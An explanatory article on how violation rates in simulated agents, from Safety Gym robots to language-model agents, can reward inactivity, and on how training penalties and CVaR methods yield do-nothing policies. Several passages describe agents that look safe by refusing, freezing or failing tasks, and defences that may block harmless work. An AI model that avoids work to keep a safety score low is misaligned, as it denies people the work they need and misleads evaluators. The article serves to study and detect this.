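# Why low violation rates in simulated agents can mislead, and how to detect agents that do nothing

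## What does a violation rate measure?

A simulated agent is a program that acts inside an artificial environment, such as a learned controller that steers a virtual robot, a driving system in a traffic simulator, or a language model that works through a mock office task with software tools. Developers run these agents in simulation to learn how they behave before their actions have real consequences. They often summarise safety as a violation rate, which is the number of times the agent broke a safety rule divided by a stated unit, such as the number of runs. A rate near zero can result from either skill or inactivity, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish them. An agent that never moves seldom collides with anything, and an agent that never calls a tool cannot delete the wrong file.

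Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a program improves by trial and error. An episode is one run of the agent, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of time. The policy is the rule, usually learned, by which the agent picks its next action. The trajectory is the full record of states, actions and events in one episode (for a language-model agent, its transcript). At each step the simulator computes a reward, a number that represents progress on the task, and the return is the sum of these rewards over the episode. Cost is a second number that goes up when the agent breaks a safety rule, and evaluators keep it separate from the reward.

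### Reward and cost

An example with money shows the reason for keeping two numbers. *Safety Gym* (2019), a post in which the AI company OpenAI released a set of test environments, describes a self-driving car that earns a sum for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designers fix the fine before training and the pay per trip is high enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The designers can instead fix an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

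Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind the same environments, write this as a constrained problem. With r for reward and c for cost at each step from 0 to T, the agent should

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the policy's episodes, and d is a limit that a human chooses. In their environments, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through clutter. The cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so twenty steps inside a danger zone give a total cost of 20.

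In a room where nothing else moves, a policy of doing nothing has an expected cost of zero, so it satisfies the constraint for any limit d the designer picks. Only the objective of maximising return favours an agent that moves, and a report that gives the cost without the return leaves that objective out.

### Three agents cross a room

In this invented example, three agents each get 100 attempts to cross a room with a stationary obstacle between the start and the goal. An attempt ends when the agent hits the obstacle, reaches the goal or runs out of time.

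| Agent | Hits | Goals | Timeouts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Careful | 4 | 90 | 6 | 4% |
| Reckless | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% |

Ranked by hit rate, the motionless agent wins. Nobody who wanted the room crossed would choose it.

The constrained problem gives a more sensible answer, but the answer depends on d. Let each goal earn a reward of 1 and each hit a cost of 1, and take the observed averages as the expected values. The returns are then 0, 0.90 and 0.70, and the costs are 0, 0.04 and 0.30. With d at 0.05, the motionless and careful agents both satisfy the constraint, and the careful one has the higher return. With d at 0.02, only the motionless agent satisfies it. One common rule of comparison, proposed by Ray and colleagues, ranks every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that meets it, so the motionless agent now comes first. That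 ranking may be reasonable. If the obstacle is a person, two hits in a hundred crossings is already a lax limit, and it may be better to leave the room uncrossed until someone builds a better agent. But the result is then that no agent in the test is fit for the task, which is different from finding that the motionless agent is the safest.

Ray and colleagues use a dominance test to compare two agents that both meet the limit. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on both return and cost rate (the average cost per step over the whole of training) and strictly better on at least one of them. If the motionless agent also incurred no cost in training and the careful agent incurred some, the careful agent does not dominate it, despite making 90 crossings to its none, because the careful agent's cost rate is higher. Only another agent with zero cost can dominate an agent with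 zero cost.

In the same paper, Ray and colleagues give a good reason to ignore that last difference. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. In the constrained problem, that point is d. If 5% is acceptable, the gap between 4% and 0% shouldn't matter, yet a table sorted by hit rate ranks the 0% agent first because of that gap alone.

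The experiment compared PPO, a standard training algorithm that received no information about costs, with PPO-Lagrangian, a variant that adapts a penalty on cost during training. Averaged over eighteen environments, with three training runs in each, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost in excess of the limit to 2.6% of PPO's figure, but its return fell to 24% of PPO's. Someone who saw only the cost figure would call this a near-complete success. The return figure shows that performance dropped, but an average of 24% could come from robots that reach their goals slowly by safe routes or from robots that mostly hang back.

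### Two ways to get a zero

The hit rate mixes two quantities. Call a hazard encounter any situation in which the agent could have committed the violation in question; in the room, that means coming within reach of the obstacle. If each episode contains at most one encounter, and a violation cannot happen outside an encounter, then

P(violation) = P(encounter) × P(violation given encounter)

If the careful agent's six timeouts all happened before it got near the obstacle, it had 94 encounters and 4 hits. Its factors are then 0.94 and 4/94 (about 0.043), which multiply to 0.04. The reckless agent encountered the obstacle in every episode, so its factors are 1.00 and 0.30, which multiply to 0.30. The motionless agent's first factor is 0 and its second is 0/0, which is undefined, so its hundred episodes give no information about how it would behave next to an obstacle.

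A fourth agent that crosses the room every time without a hit has factors of 1.00 and 0, so its hit rate is 0%, the same as the motionless agent's. An agent can also lower its hit rate by moving only occasionally. A fifth agent could drive exactly as the reckless one does but set off in only ten episodes out of a hundred, and hit the obstacle in three of those ten. Its hit rate would be 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%, which is lower than the careful agent's 4%, even though it is about seven times as likely to crash when it meets the obstacle.

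Only the second factor describes how well an agent avoids harm once harm is possible. Staying clear of hazards is often a skill too, as when a robot takes a longer route to avoid them and still reaches its goal. But the first factor, exposure, is equally low for that robot and for one that stayed at the door, so telling them apart requires counting the goals each one reached. The product of the two factors is still useful for estimating how many collisions to expect next year, because that number also depends on exposure.

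The second factor can also mislead, because agents can differ in the encounters they get into. An agent that approaches only easy obstacles will have few violations per encounter. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by simulating a collision avoidance system on a set of close encounters, drawn from a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other, and counting near mid-air collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Every simulated run is an encounter by construction, so the first factor is 1 for every system under test and the collision rate measures only the second.

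*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) compares ways of training the vision component of an aircraft collision avoidance system. Every encounter in its test set ends in a near collision if the aircraft takes no avoiding action. A system that does nothing would therefore get the worst possible score, although it would get the best possible score in scenarios where inaction is safe.

Aviation's standard metric, the risk ratio, builds the same comparison into a formula. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) computes it for pilots who spot each other by eye:

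risk ratio = P(near collision with avoidance) / P(near collision without avoidance)

Both probabilities come from the same encounters. A system that never manoeuvres leaves every flight path unchanged, so its ratio is exactly 1 for any set of encounters. The study also splits the near collisions in the numerator into unresolved ones, which would have happened anyway, and induced ones, which the avoidance manoeuvre created. A do-nothing system has no induced near collisions, so reporting only that count would make inactivity look better than it is, just as the raw hit rate does in the room.

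### Safety and liveness

This problem also arises in proving that computer programs are correct. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the claims one has to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety claim is that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. Lamport notes that executions in which only one process ever runs make no difference to the safety proof, but that one must exclude them before proving liveness.

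Lamport gives an even simpler example in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of an online tutorial. Mutual exclusion requires that only one process at a time execute certain stretches of code, called critical sections. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies this requirement.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a precise definition of liveness. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences.

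- A property is a safety property if every execution that breaks it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage. One hit is enough to refute "the robot never hits the obstacle", and nothing the robot does later will change that.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can still continue into an execution that satisfies it. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" is of this kind. However long the robot has stood at the door, it might still set off.

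They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the room example, "cross without a hit" combines the safety property "no hit before the goal" with the liveness property "reach the goal eventually". A hit rate measures only the safety property, so the motionless agent gets a perfect score.

People often make the stronger claim that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), an issue of the software newsletter Computer Things, makes it in nearly those words. The claim is correct for one class of rules, those that list the actions the agent must not take in each state and never list the null action. An agent that takes the null action at every step never takes a listed action, so it never breaks such a rule, whatever the environment does. "Do not send the customer's data to outsiders"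 and "do not drive into the obstacle" are rules of this kind.

Many rules forbid states of the world instead, and the proof fails for those. Doing nothing is then safe only if the starting state is acceptable and the environment never moves from an acceptable state to a forbidden one on its own. Deadlines are the simplest example of a rule that inaction can break, because time passes whatever the agent does. The same newsletter correctly lists "respond within 100ms" as a safety property, since the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and a system that does nothing will miss the deadline every time. Lamport's tutorial makes the same point about a program that must finish in less than a billion years. This applies to simulation because every episode has a time limit. No finite run can refute "eventually reaches the goal", but one can refute "reaches the goal within 60 seconds". A test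 with timeouts thus turns the liveness claim into a safety claim that an evaluator can check. The motionless agent's 100 timeouts are formally 100 safety violations, odd as that label sounds, but the hit rate doesn't count them.

Obstacles can move by themselves too. Safety Gym includes "gremlins", fast-moving objects that the robot must not touch, and a robot parked in the path of one can run up a cost without acting at all. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, had to settle what safety means in such a setting before they could prove anything about it. One definition they use is passive safety, under which the robot must not be moving when a collision happens:

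robot speed ≠ 0 → distance to every obstacle > 0

For a robot that never moves, the condition on the left is false, so the whole formula is true even while something is running into it. Go back to the room and let the obstacle patrol. Say that it runs into the motionless agent in 20 of the 100 episodes (again an invented figure). An evaluator who counts every contact will report a hit rate of 20%. One who counts only passive-safety violations will report 0% from the same trajectories. Neither is wrong, but the second has restored the old advantage of standing still by assigning the blame elsewhere. Mitsch and colleagues point out a further gap, that passive safety lets a robot stop in a place where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. They therefore also prove a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which obliges the robot to leave others enough room to brake. (Inaction can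 do harm in less direct ways as well, for instance when someone was relying on the agent.)

They observe that a trivial controller can be safe by never moving, or live by driving at full speed towards the goal and ignoring every obstacle. To prove both safety and liveness, they needed extra assumptions, because an unrestricted obstacle could block each new route as the robot planned it. A low goal count therefore doesn't prove that an agent is passive, since the scenario may have had no route to the goal.

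Even when the requirements include liveness, a system can satisfy them without making progress towards its goal. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) automatically generate robot supervisors, the programs that decide which of a robot's capabilities to start next, from logical specifications. Each specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees", and the guarantees can include progress towards a goal. A supervisor can sometimes make one of the assumptions fail, which satisfies the specification without the promised progress. For one way of formalising retries after a failed action, Conner and colleagues obtained supervisors that met their specification but could still enter cycles from which the goal was unreachable. A robot in such a cycle may keep issuing commands, so a check for motionlessness could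 miss it. Their software now searches each generated supervisor for deadlocks and for states with no path to the goal, and does not build an executable controller if it confirms one.

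## How can an average hide an inactive agent?

To calculate a violation rate, an evaluator has to choose what to divide the violations by, which episodes to include, and how to combine results from different scenarios. Each choice can make an agent that does very little look safe, even if the evaluator counts every violation correctly.

### Steps, episodes and goals

Suppose an agent hits an obstacle 4 times in 100 episodes of 40 steps each. That is 4 hits in 4,000 steps, or 1 per 1,000 steps. Now make the same agent wait for 160 steps before it sets off. Its episodes last 200 steps, the same 4 hits are spread over 20,000 steps, and the rate falls to 0.2 per 1,000. The agent drives no better than before. If it reaches the goal in 90 episodes either way, the possible rates are:

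| Agent | Hits per 1,000 steps | Hits per episode | Hits per goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off at once | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.044 |
| Waits 160 steps first | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.044 |
| Never sets off | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Counting hits per episode removes the benefit of waiting, but an agent can still benefit from setting off only occasionally. Counting hits per goal reached removes both benefits. The agent that drove recklessly in only ten of its hundred attempts at the room had 3 hits. If it reached the goal in the other 7 of those ten, it has 0.43 hits per goal, the same as the reckless agent. However, this measure penalises an agent for scenarios with no route to the goal, and it fluctuates when the agent reaches only a few goals.

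Rates per unit of time have the same weakness as rates per step. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk towards a target in lunar gravity and hold its arm there in a given position. They report the percentage of each episode that the robot spends outside each limit, which is 11.58% for the walking speed limit of 0.25 metres per second. Every episode lasts ten seconds, however near the target is. A robot with half a metre to walk can arrive in two seconds and stand there for the other eight, which also count in the denominator. On average, the robot spends about 1.16 seconds per episode above the speed limit. If it walked for four seconds in a typical episode (an invented figure), it would be speeding for 29% of its walking time.

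Summarizing the unsafe steps differently doesn't necessarily help. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a total cost treats one long violation like several brief ones. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 in one and 3 in the other. Their proposed measure divides that longest run by the length of the episode. This distinguishes the two paths, but an agent can still lower its score by waiting. A run of 8 unsafe steps scores 0.20 in an episode of 40 steps, and adding 160 steps of waiting lowers the score to 0.04.

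### Episodes that end early

Many simulators stop an episode at the first serious violation. This makes sense for training, but it distorts any rate based on time. The lunar robot's policy issues 50 commands per second, so a full 10-second episode has 500 steps. If 500 of 5,000 robots fall over halfway through and the simulator stops each episode at the fall, each fallen robot adds only one unsafe step, and the robots spend about 0.02% of the total time fallen. If the simulator keeps running while they lie on the ground, the figure is 5%.

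Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoided this by running all 5,000 test episodes to their full length. They recorded no falls, no excessive foot impacts and no ground contact by any part of the robot except its feet. Because a violation would not have ended the episode, they could measure this zero directly. In a separate test on easy terrain, the same policy brought the end of the arm to within 3.22 centimetres of its target on average, which is good evidence that the robot was working. The main limitation is that the 5,000 episodes also took place on easy terrain, so the zero is weak evidence about steep craters.

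Early endings also distort comparisons between agents that survive for different lengths of time. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments. In some tasks the agent must select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the episode immediately. One version of the agent had no added constraint, and in others software blocked the wrong action. Over 20 episodes the unconstrained agent took 220 actions, while the constrained versions took 625.

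If each agent had made exactly one violation in 14 of its 20 episodes, the agent with 220 actions would have 64 violations per 1,000 actions and the agent with 625 would have 22, although the same number of episodes had a violation. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the share of episodes with at least one violation as their main measure in ScienceWorld. That share was 70% without the constraint and 0% with it.

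This measure has the opposite bias, because it favors agents that give up early. If every action carries an independent 1% chance of a violation, an agent that takes 11 actions per episode will violate the rule in about 10% of episodes, and one that takes 31 will do so in about 27%. That doesn't undermine the result here, because the constrained agent acted almost three times as often and still had no violations. Zero violations were close to guaranteed because the software blocks the forbidden action. But the average task score also rose from 44.5 to 54.6, so the agent didn't avoid violations by doing less of the task.

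The choice of measure matters less when agents act about equally often. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where Zhao and colleagues capped every episode at 15 steps, the versions took between 579 and 744 actions, and both measures led to the same conclusion. Publishing the number of actions next to any violation rate would help readers check whether the agents acted about equally often.

### Leaving out failed runs

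One way to stop an inactive agent from getting a good score is to drop failed runs from the denominator. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of defences for language-model agents. A separate model judges each run as failed, safe, partially unsafe or fully unsafe, and the unsafe behaviour rate is the share of unsafe runs among those not marked as failed. An agent that fails every task then has an undefined rate (0/0) instead of 0%.

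The correction is incomplete because some inactive runs are not failures. The benchmark behind the test has 2,000 tasks, and refusing is the right action in 1,265 of them. A correct refusal counts as safe, so if an agent refuses everything, its runs on those tasks stay in the denominator and lower its unsafe rate there.

Dropping failures also changes which tasks the evaluator measures. In an invented example, an agent completes 50 easy tasks and 50 risky ones, acting unsafely in 1 of the easy tasks and 20 of the risky ones, so its unsafe rate is 21%. If it gave up on every risky task, the rate over the remaining 50 would be 2%. If it gave up on every easy task instead, the rate would be 40%. Its behaviour on the tasks it completes is the same in all three cases. Dropping failures can therefore lower or raise the unsafe rate, depending on whether the agent fails mostly on risky tasks or easy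 ones.

The published results include a case where this matters. In one configuration, a second agent criticises each action that the main agent proposes. Lin and colleagues ran 200 tasks under six conditions (no attack and five kinds of attack), which makes 1,200 runs. If every run without a meaningful response counts as failed, their percentages for one of the models correspond to these counts:

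| | Unsafe | Safe | Failed | Unsafe, without failures | Unsafe, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 467 | 571 | 162 | 45.0% | 38.9% |
| With defences | 246 | 689 | 265 | 26.3% | 20.5% |

The defences clearly did something useful, because safe runs rose by 118. But unsafe runs fell by 221, and failures rose by the other 103. Lin and colleagues interpret the drop in completed tasks as unsafe completions that the defences blocked. This is plausible, but the totals would be the same if the defences had also blocked some harmless work while making other runs safe. Settling the question requires comparing each task with and without the defences.

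An agent can also do something harmful and then fail its task. If each run gets only one label and the judge chooses "failed", that harm is left out of the violation rate. Publishing the counts of unsafe, safe and failed runs, and recording harm separately from task success, avoids most of these problems.

### Mixing in scenarios without hazards

An agent can also be inactive only when there is a hazard. Suppose that 20 of 100 test scenarios contain a hazard, and an agent completes the other 80 but freezes as soon as it detects a hazard. Overall, it reaches 80% of its goals and hits nothing, so it looks cautious and fairly competent. Splitting the results by scenario type shows that it reached 80 of 80 goals without a hazard and 0 of 20 with one. Pooling the scenarios also makes a careless agent look safer. An agent that hits something in 4 of the 20 hazardous scenarios has a hit rate of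 4% overall, but 20% in the scenarios where a hit was possible.

OpenAI's Safety Gym environments have three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, level 1 contains some hazards, and level 2 is dense with them. Ray and colleagues use level 0 only to check that agents can learn the task, and leave it out of their safety averages. This is the right approach, though level 0 is also useful as a control. If an agent reaches goals there but not among hazards, we know that it can at least move.

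Even the average over levels 1 and 2 hides a large difference between them. PPO-Lagrangian's return averaged 24% of PPO's, but it was 35% at level 1 and 13% at level 2. Its cost in excess of the limit was 3.4% of PPO's at level 1 and 1.9% at level 2. The robots therefore looked slightly safer at level 2, where they achieved less. This could be because they held back more as the number of hazards increased, or because they took longer detours.

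Mixing different rules can mislead in the other direction. When Zhao and colleagues applied all their rules to the constrained ScienceWorld agent, they counted 78 violations instead of zero. All 78 broke a rule against repeating an action that had changed nothing, and the repeated action was looking around. They excluded these violations because that rule was the same in every version and they wanted to evaluate the rule about order. But a separate count of repeated actions that change nothing is still worth keeping to help detect inactive agents.

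### Averaging scores over tasks

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures for a training run: the average return of the final policy, the average cost of the final policy, and the cost rate over training. Returns and costs vary a lot between environments, so they divide each measure by the result that PPO achieved in the same environment:

normalised return = return / PPO's return

normalised violation = max(0, cost − d) / (PPO's cost − d)

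normalised cost rate = cost rate / PPO's cost rate

They set the cost limit d to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. If PPO's cost is 75 and a constrained agent's cost is 30, the normalised violation is 5/50, or 0.1. Any agent with a cost of 25 or less gets 0. They also give the second denominator a tiny minimum value, in case PPO itself stays within the limit. They then average each measure over environments and training runs.

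The suite has three robots: Point, which can turn and drive on a flat surface; Car, with two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. These are PPO-Lagrangian's results for each:

| Robot | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.278 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.238 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The overall return of 0.24 hides the algorithm's failure with Doggo, which earned no return, while the other two robots reached more than a third of full performance. Doggo also had the lowest cost rate of the three, so it would come first in a ranking by cost rate. Plain PPO learned to walk with Doggo, so the robot's body wasn't the obstacle. A return of zero doesn't prove that Doggo stood still, since a robot that fell over or shuffled about without getting closer to its goals could also earn nothing.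 These figures are from 2019 and don't show how well current methods control a walking robot, but any benchmark that publishes one average over many tasks can hide a failure in the same way.

Averaging over training can hide inactivity too. A cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows a cost rate of 0.025. A robot might incur a cost in 5% of its first million steps and then stop moving for the remaining nine million. Its cost rate over the whole run would be 0.005, a fifth of the rate of a robot that reached goals throughout the run while staying exactly at the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can average away bad behaviour early in training. In this example, the additional steps lower the rate without providing evidence of learning, so it helps to plot return and cost over time instead of publishing only the final cost rate.

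### Reading return and cost side by side

Ray and colleagues also apply their dominance test to whole algorithms, using the normalised averages. If two algorithms roughly satisfy the constraint, one dominates the other only if it does better on both return and cost rate. CPO, an algorithm that recalculates its penalty at every update, had 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of PPO's excess cost, so it fails to satisfy the constraint.

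Two algorithms come close to satisfying it. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines the same adaptive penalty with a different training algorithm, had a return of 0.331 and a cost rate of 0.265, against 0.24 and 0.245 for PPO-Lagrangian. Neither dominates, because TRPO-Lagrangian has both a higher return and a higher cost rate. The same is true on Doggo alone, where TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.054 and its cost rate 0.277. PPO-Lagrangian's return there was exactly zero, but it wasn't dominated because its cost rate was lower. The rule can still discard algorithms that are worse on both measures, but an evaluator also has to set a minimum return to exclude inactive ones.

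*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, includes tasks in which a robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost based on its speed, so standing still incurs the least cost. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, describes a similar trade-off between algorithms. In training on four tasks, P3O had steadier costs but slightly lower rewards than PPO-Lagrangian, and PCPO differed from CPO in much the same way. The study's plots omit data points more than three standard deviations away, which could include rare episodes with very high costs, so they are better evidence about typical behaviour than about the worst cases.

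In a more recent example, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained one policy for the lunar robot with all its constraints and another without the soft ones, which are limits, such as the speed limit, that the robot may exceed briefly. The policy without soft constraints broke the speed limit 22.66% of the time, compared with 11.58% for the fully constrained one, and exceeded the knee torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006%. Both policies followed their targets about equally well. Most of the reduction in violations therefore came with little loss of performance, which shows that an agent with a low violation rate doesn't have to have a low return.

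Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that a policy that never broke the speed limit would have to give up the farthest targets. These are 2.5 metres ahead, which is exactly how far the robot can walk in ten seconds at the limit of 0.25 metres per second, leaving no time to start slowly or position its arm. A policy that gave up these targets would rank first in a table of speed violations. An evaluator would notice the missing targets only by listing success by distance, because an average would combine them with the many targets that the robot can reach within the limit.

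## Why does training sometimes produce an agent that does nothing?

Doing nothing may be the best policy for the problem the designers specified, or training may have got stuck on it even though a better policy existed. In the first case, the designers need a different objective or a more capable agent. In the second, they need a different way of training. Either can happen with a simple fixed penalty for each collision.

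### Fixed penalties

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −p for a hit. If it reaches the goal in a share g of its episodes and hits something in a share h, its average return is

return = g − p × h

An agent that stands still scores 0, so moving is better only while the penalty p is below the break-even value g/h. The careful agent from the room example, with 90% goals and 4% hits, scores 0.90 − 0.04p, so its break-even penalty is 22.5. If the designers set p at 25 because they think a hit is 25 times as bad as a goal is good, the careful agent scores −0.10 and standing still is the better policy. In that case the training has worked correctly, because the careful agent falls short of the designers' own standard.

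Much lower penalties can also cause inactivity, because agents start out unskilled. Early in training, an agent may perform like the reckless one, with 70% goals and 30% hits, which gives it a break-even penalty of only 2.33. With p at 10, careful driving earns 0.50, standing still earns 0 and reckless driving earns −2.30. Learning to drive carefully would earn the agent the most in the long run, but moving less can raise its return immediately.

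Many training methods use a policy gradient, which means that they change the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average return. Suppose the agent sets off in a fraction f of its episodes and otherwise stays put. Its return is then

return = f × (g − p × h)

While the bracket is negative, lowering f raises the return. Better driving raises it too, but only in proportion to f. Once the agent sets off in only 1 episode out of 100, the same improvement in driving adds a hundredth as much to the return as it did at the start, and the other 99 episodes contain no driving to learn from. If f reaches zero before the agent drives well enough to make the bracket positive, learning stops and the agent stays put.

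One remedy is to begin with a penalty below 2.33 and raise it as the agent improves, always keeping it below the current break-even value. Another is to give timeouts a negative reward. If an agent that stands still until timeout receives −1, the reckless agent's break-even penalty rises from 2.33 to 5.67. However, this also encourages the agent to set off when the designers would rather it stayed put.

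*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, describes what happened when the penalty for side effects varied in size in SafeLife. SafeLife is a set of tasks on a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. Side effects are damage to patterns that the agent had no need to disturb.

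In one task, the agent has to remove patterns. Below a penalty of about 0.35, the exact value made little difference to performance or safety. Above it, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to nearly zero. No setting gave both good performance and few side effects, because safety improved only after performance had fallen. We would expect this if the agents crossed a break-even point and gave up on the task, though they may have kept walking around in empty parts of the grid.

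In a second task, the agent has to create patterns in marked squares, with other patterns in the way. Weights & Biases scored the results as

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that takes no actions for 1,000 steps scores 0. Every trained agent scored below 0, whatever its penalty. Some had moderately high rewards and others had few side effects, but none had both. So training doesn't always find the do-nothing policy, even when that policy would have scored higher. In a third task, walking to an exit, larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the agents didn't reliably learn to avoid the fragile patterns at any penalty.

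The pattern-creation task also shows how the discount factor, γ, can discourage action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. Agents exploring the grid often created a pattern and then destroyed it by accident. With γ at 0.97, an agent that earns 1 point for a pattern and loses it 50 steps later still has a net gain of 0.78 points. With γ at 1, the gain and loss cancel, so the agent has no reason to create the pattern. Weights & Biases kept γ at 0.97 for this reason.

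### Penalties that rise during training

Constrained learning methods replace the fixed penalty with an adjustable one, called a Lagrange multiplier. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, write the problem as follows, with R for the return, J for the cost, d for the limit and λ for the multiplier:

maximise over policies, and minimise over λ ≥ 0: R − λ(J − d)

Training alternates between two steps. The first changes the policy to raise R − λJ. The second changes the multiplier, with a step size η:

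new λ = max(0, λ + η(J − d))

The multiplier λ rises for as long as the cost exceeds the limit, whether or not the agent is getting better at the task. The reckless agent has a cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.5 (both invented), each update adds 0.125 to λ, which passes the break-even value of 2.33 after 19 updates. If the agent hasn't learned to drive more safely by then, the first step starts to favour standing still.

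Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier can come down again. Once the agent stops moving, its cost is 0 and λ falls by 0.025 per update, a fifth as fast as it rose. If λ had reached 3 by the time the agent stopped, it would take 27 updates to fall below 2.33 and make reckless driving worthwhile again. Even then, the agent will benefit only if it still sets off occasionally and discovers that moving now scores better than staying still. If the limit is zero, λ never falls, because J − d is zero for a motionless agent.

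A smaller step size for λ gives the agent more time to learn before the penalty grows too large. At a tenth of the step size, λ would take about 187 updates to reach 2.33. However, the agent also keeps hitting things for longer during training.

The experiments of He and colleagues only partly support this account. In Safety Gym, they trained agents with PPO-Lagrangian, which uses such a multiplier, and with CPO. Neither reached zero violations with a limit of zero. He and colleagues then tried negative limits, which no policy can satisfy. With a limit of −1, CPO had no violations, but its performance dropped significantly. They explain that when a limit is impossible to meet, CPO updates the policy using only the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. By the formula above, its multiplier should keep rising when the limit is negative, so one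 might have expected the agent to stop moving. He and colleagues explain that the negative limit barely changed the penalty at each policy update.

They also tried penalizing the robot for every step that took it closer to the nearest hazard, even if it never touched one. A robot that stands still never incurs this penalty. CPO quickly learned a policy with no violations, but performance again suffered, whereas PPO-Lagrangian got close to zero violations with a satisfactory return. Whether a cost function suppresses useful behaviour can therefore depend on the algorithm.

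He et al. search automatically for a better cost function. They start with 50 random candidates, each a small neural network with 41 parameters that adds an extra cost to the original one. They train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each candidate, keep the 10% of candidates with the fewest violations, change these at random and repeat. If more than 10% reach zero violations, they choose among those by return. Without this rule, a cost function that makes the robot stop could rank as high as one that lets it work. They report that the resulting agents committed no violations and earned returns comparable to those of ordinary CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but the first round of the search alone takes 100 training runs.

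### Training on the worst episodes

Some designers care less about the average episode than about the worst ones. A common measure for this is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns:

CVaR = E[R | R ≤ q]

Here q is the α-quantile, the return that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. With α = 0.05 and 100 episodes, CVaR is the mean of the five lowest returns.

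This measure can make standing still the best policy at any penalty. The careful agent's five worst episodes are its four hits and one of its timeouts, so its CVaR is −0.8p, while the motionless agent's is 0. With p at 10, the careful agent scores higher only if α is above 0.5, which means averaging over more than the worst half of its episodes. If every moving agent sometimes fails at a task, a designer who chooses a small α is in effect selecting for an agent that doesn't move.

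Training on CVaR can also produce an inactive agent when a better policy exists. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, takes 32 points on average. The expected loss to the guard is therefore 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose through the extra steps on the long route. The short route is better on average, but the long route has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. An agent that reaches neither the guard nor the target scores exactly −32.

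The standard training method runs a batch of N episodes, discards all but the worst αN and changes the policy in the direction

(1/αN) × sum over the worst episodes of (R − q) × ∇ log P(the episode's actions)

The last factor is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. R − q is negative for episodes below the quantile, so the update makes their actions less likely, with a stronger effect for worse episodes.

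Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns all have the same value. If β is greater than α, the quantile q equals that value. The method discards every episode with a higher return, and R − q is zero for every episode it keeps, so the update is zero and the policy doesn't change, even if many of the discarded episodes reached the target. They call this "blindness to success".

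The method could escape if, by luck, a batch contained so few of these worst returns that the estimated quantile rose above them. The first theorem in the paper limits the probability of this happening within n updates:

P(escape) ≤ n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch, α at 0.05 and β at 0.25, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million. Running more episodes per batch makes escape even less likely, because a larger batch represents the policy's usual results more closely. If β is only slightly above α, however, the upper bound on this probability is too loose to be useful. For β = 0.06, it exceeds 1 after two updates.

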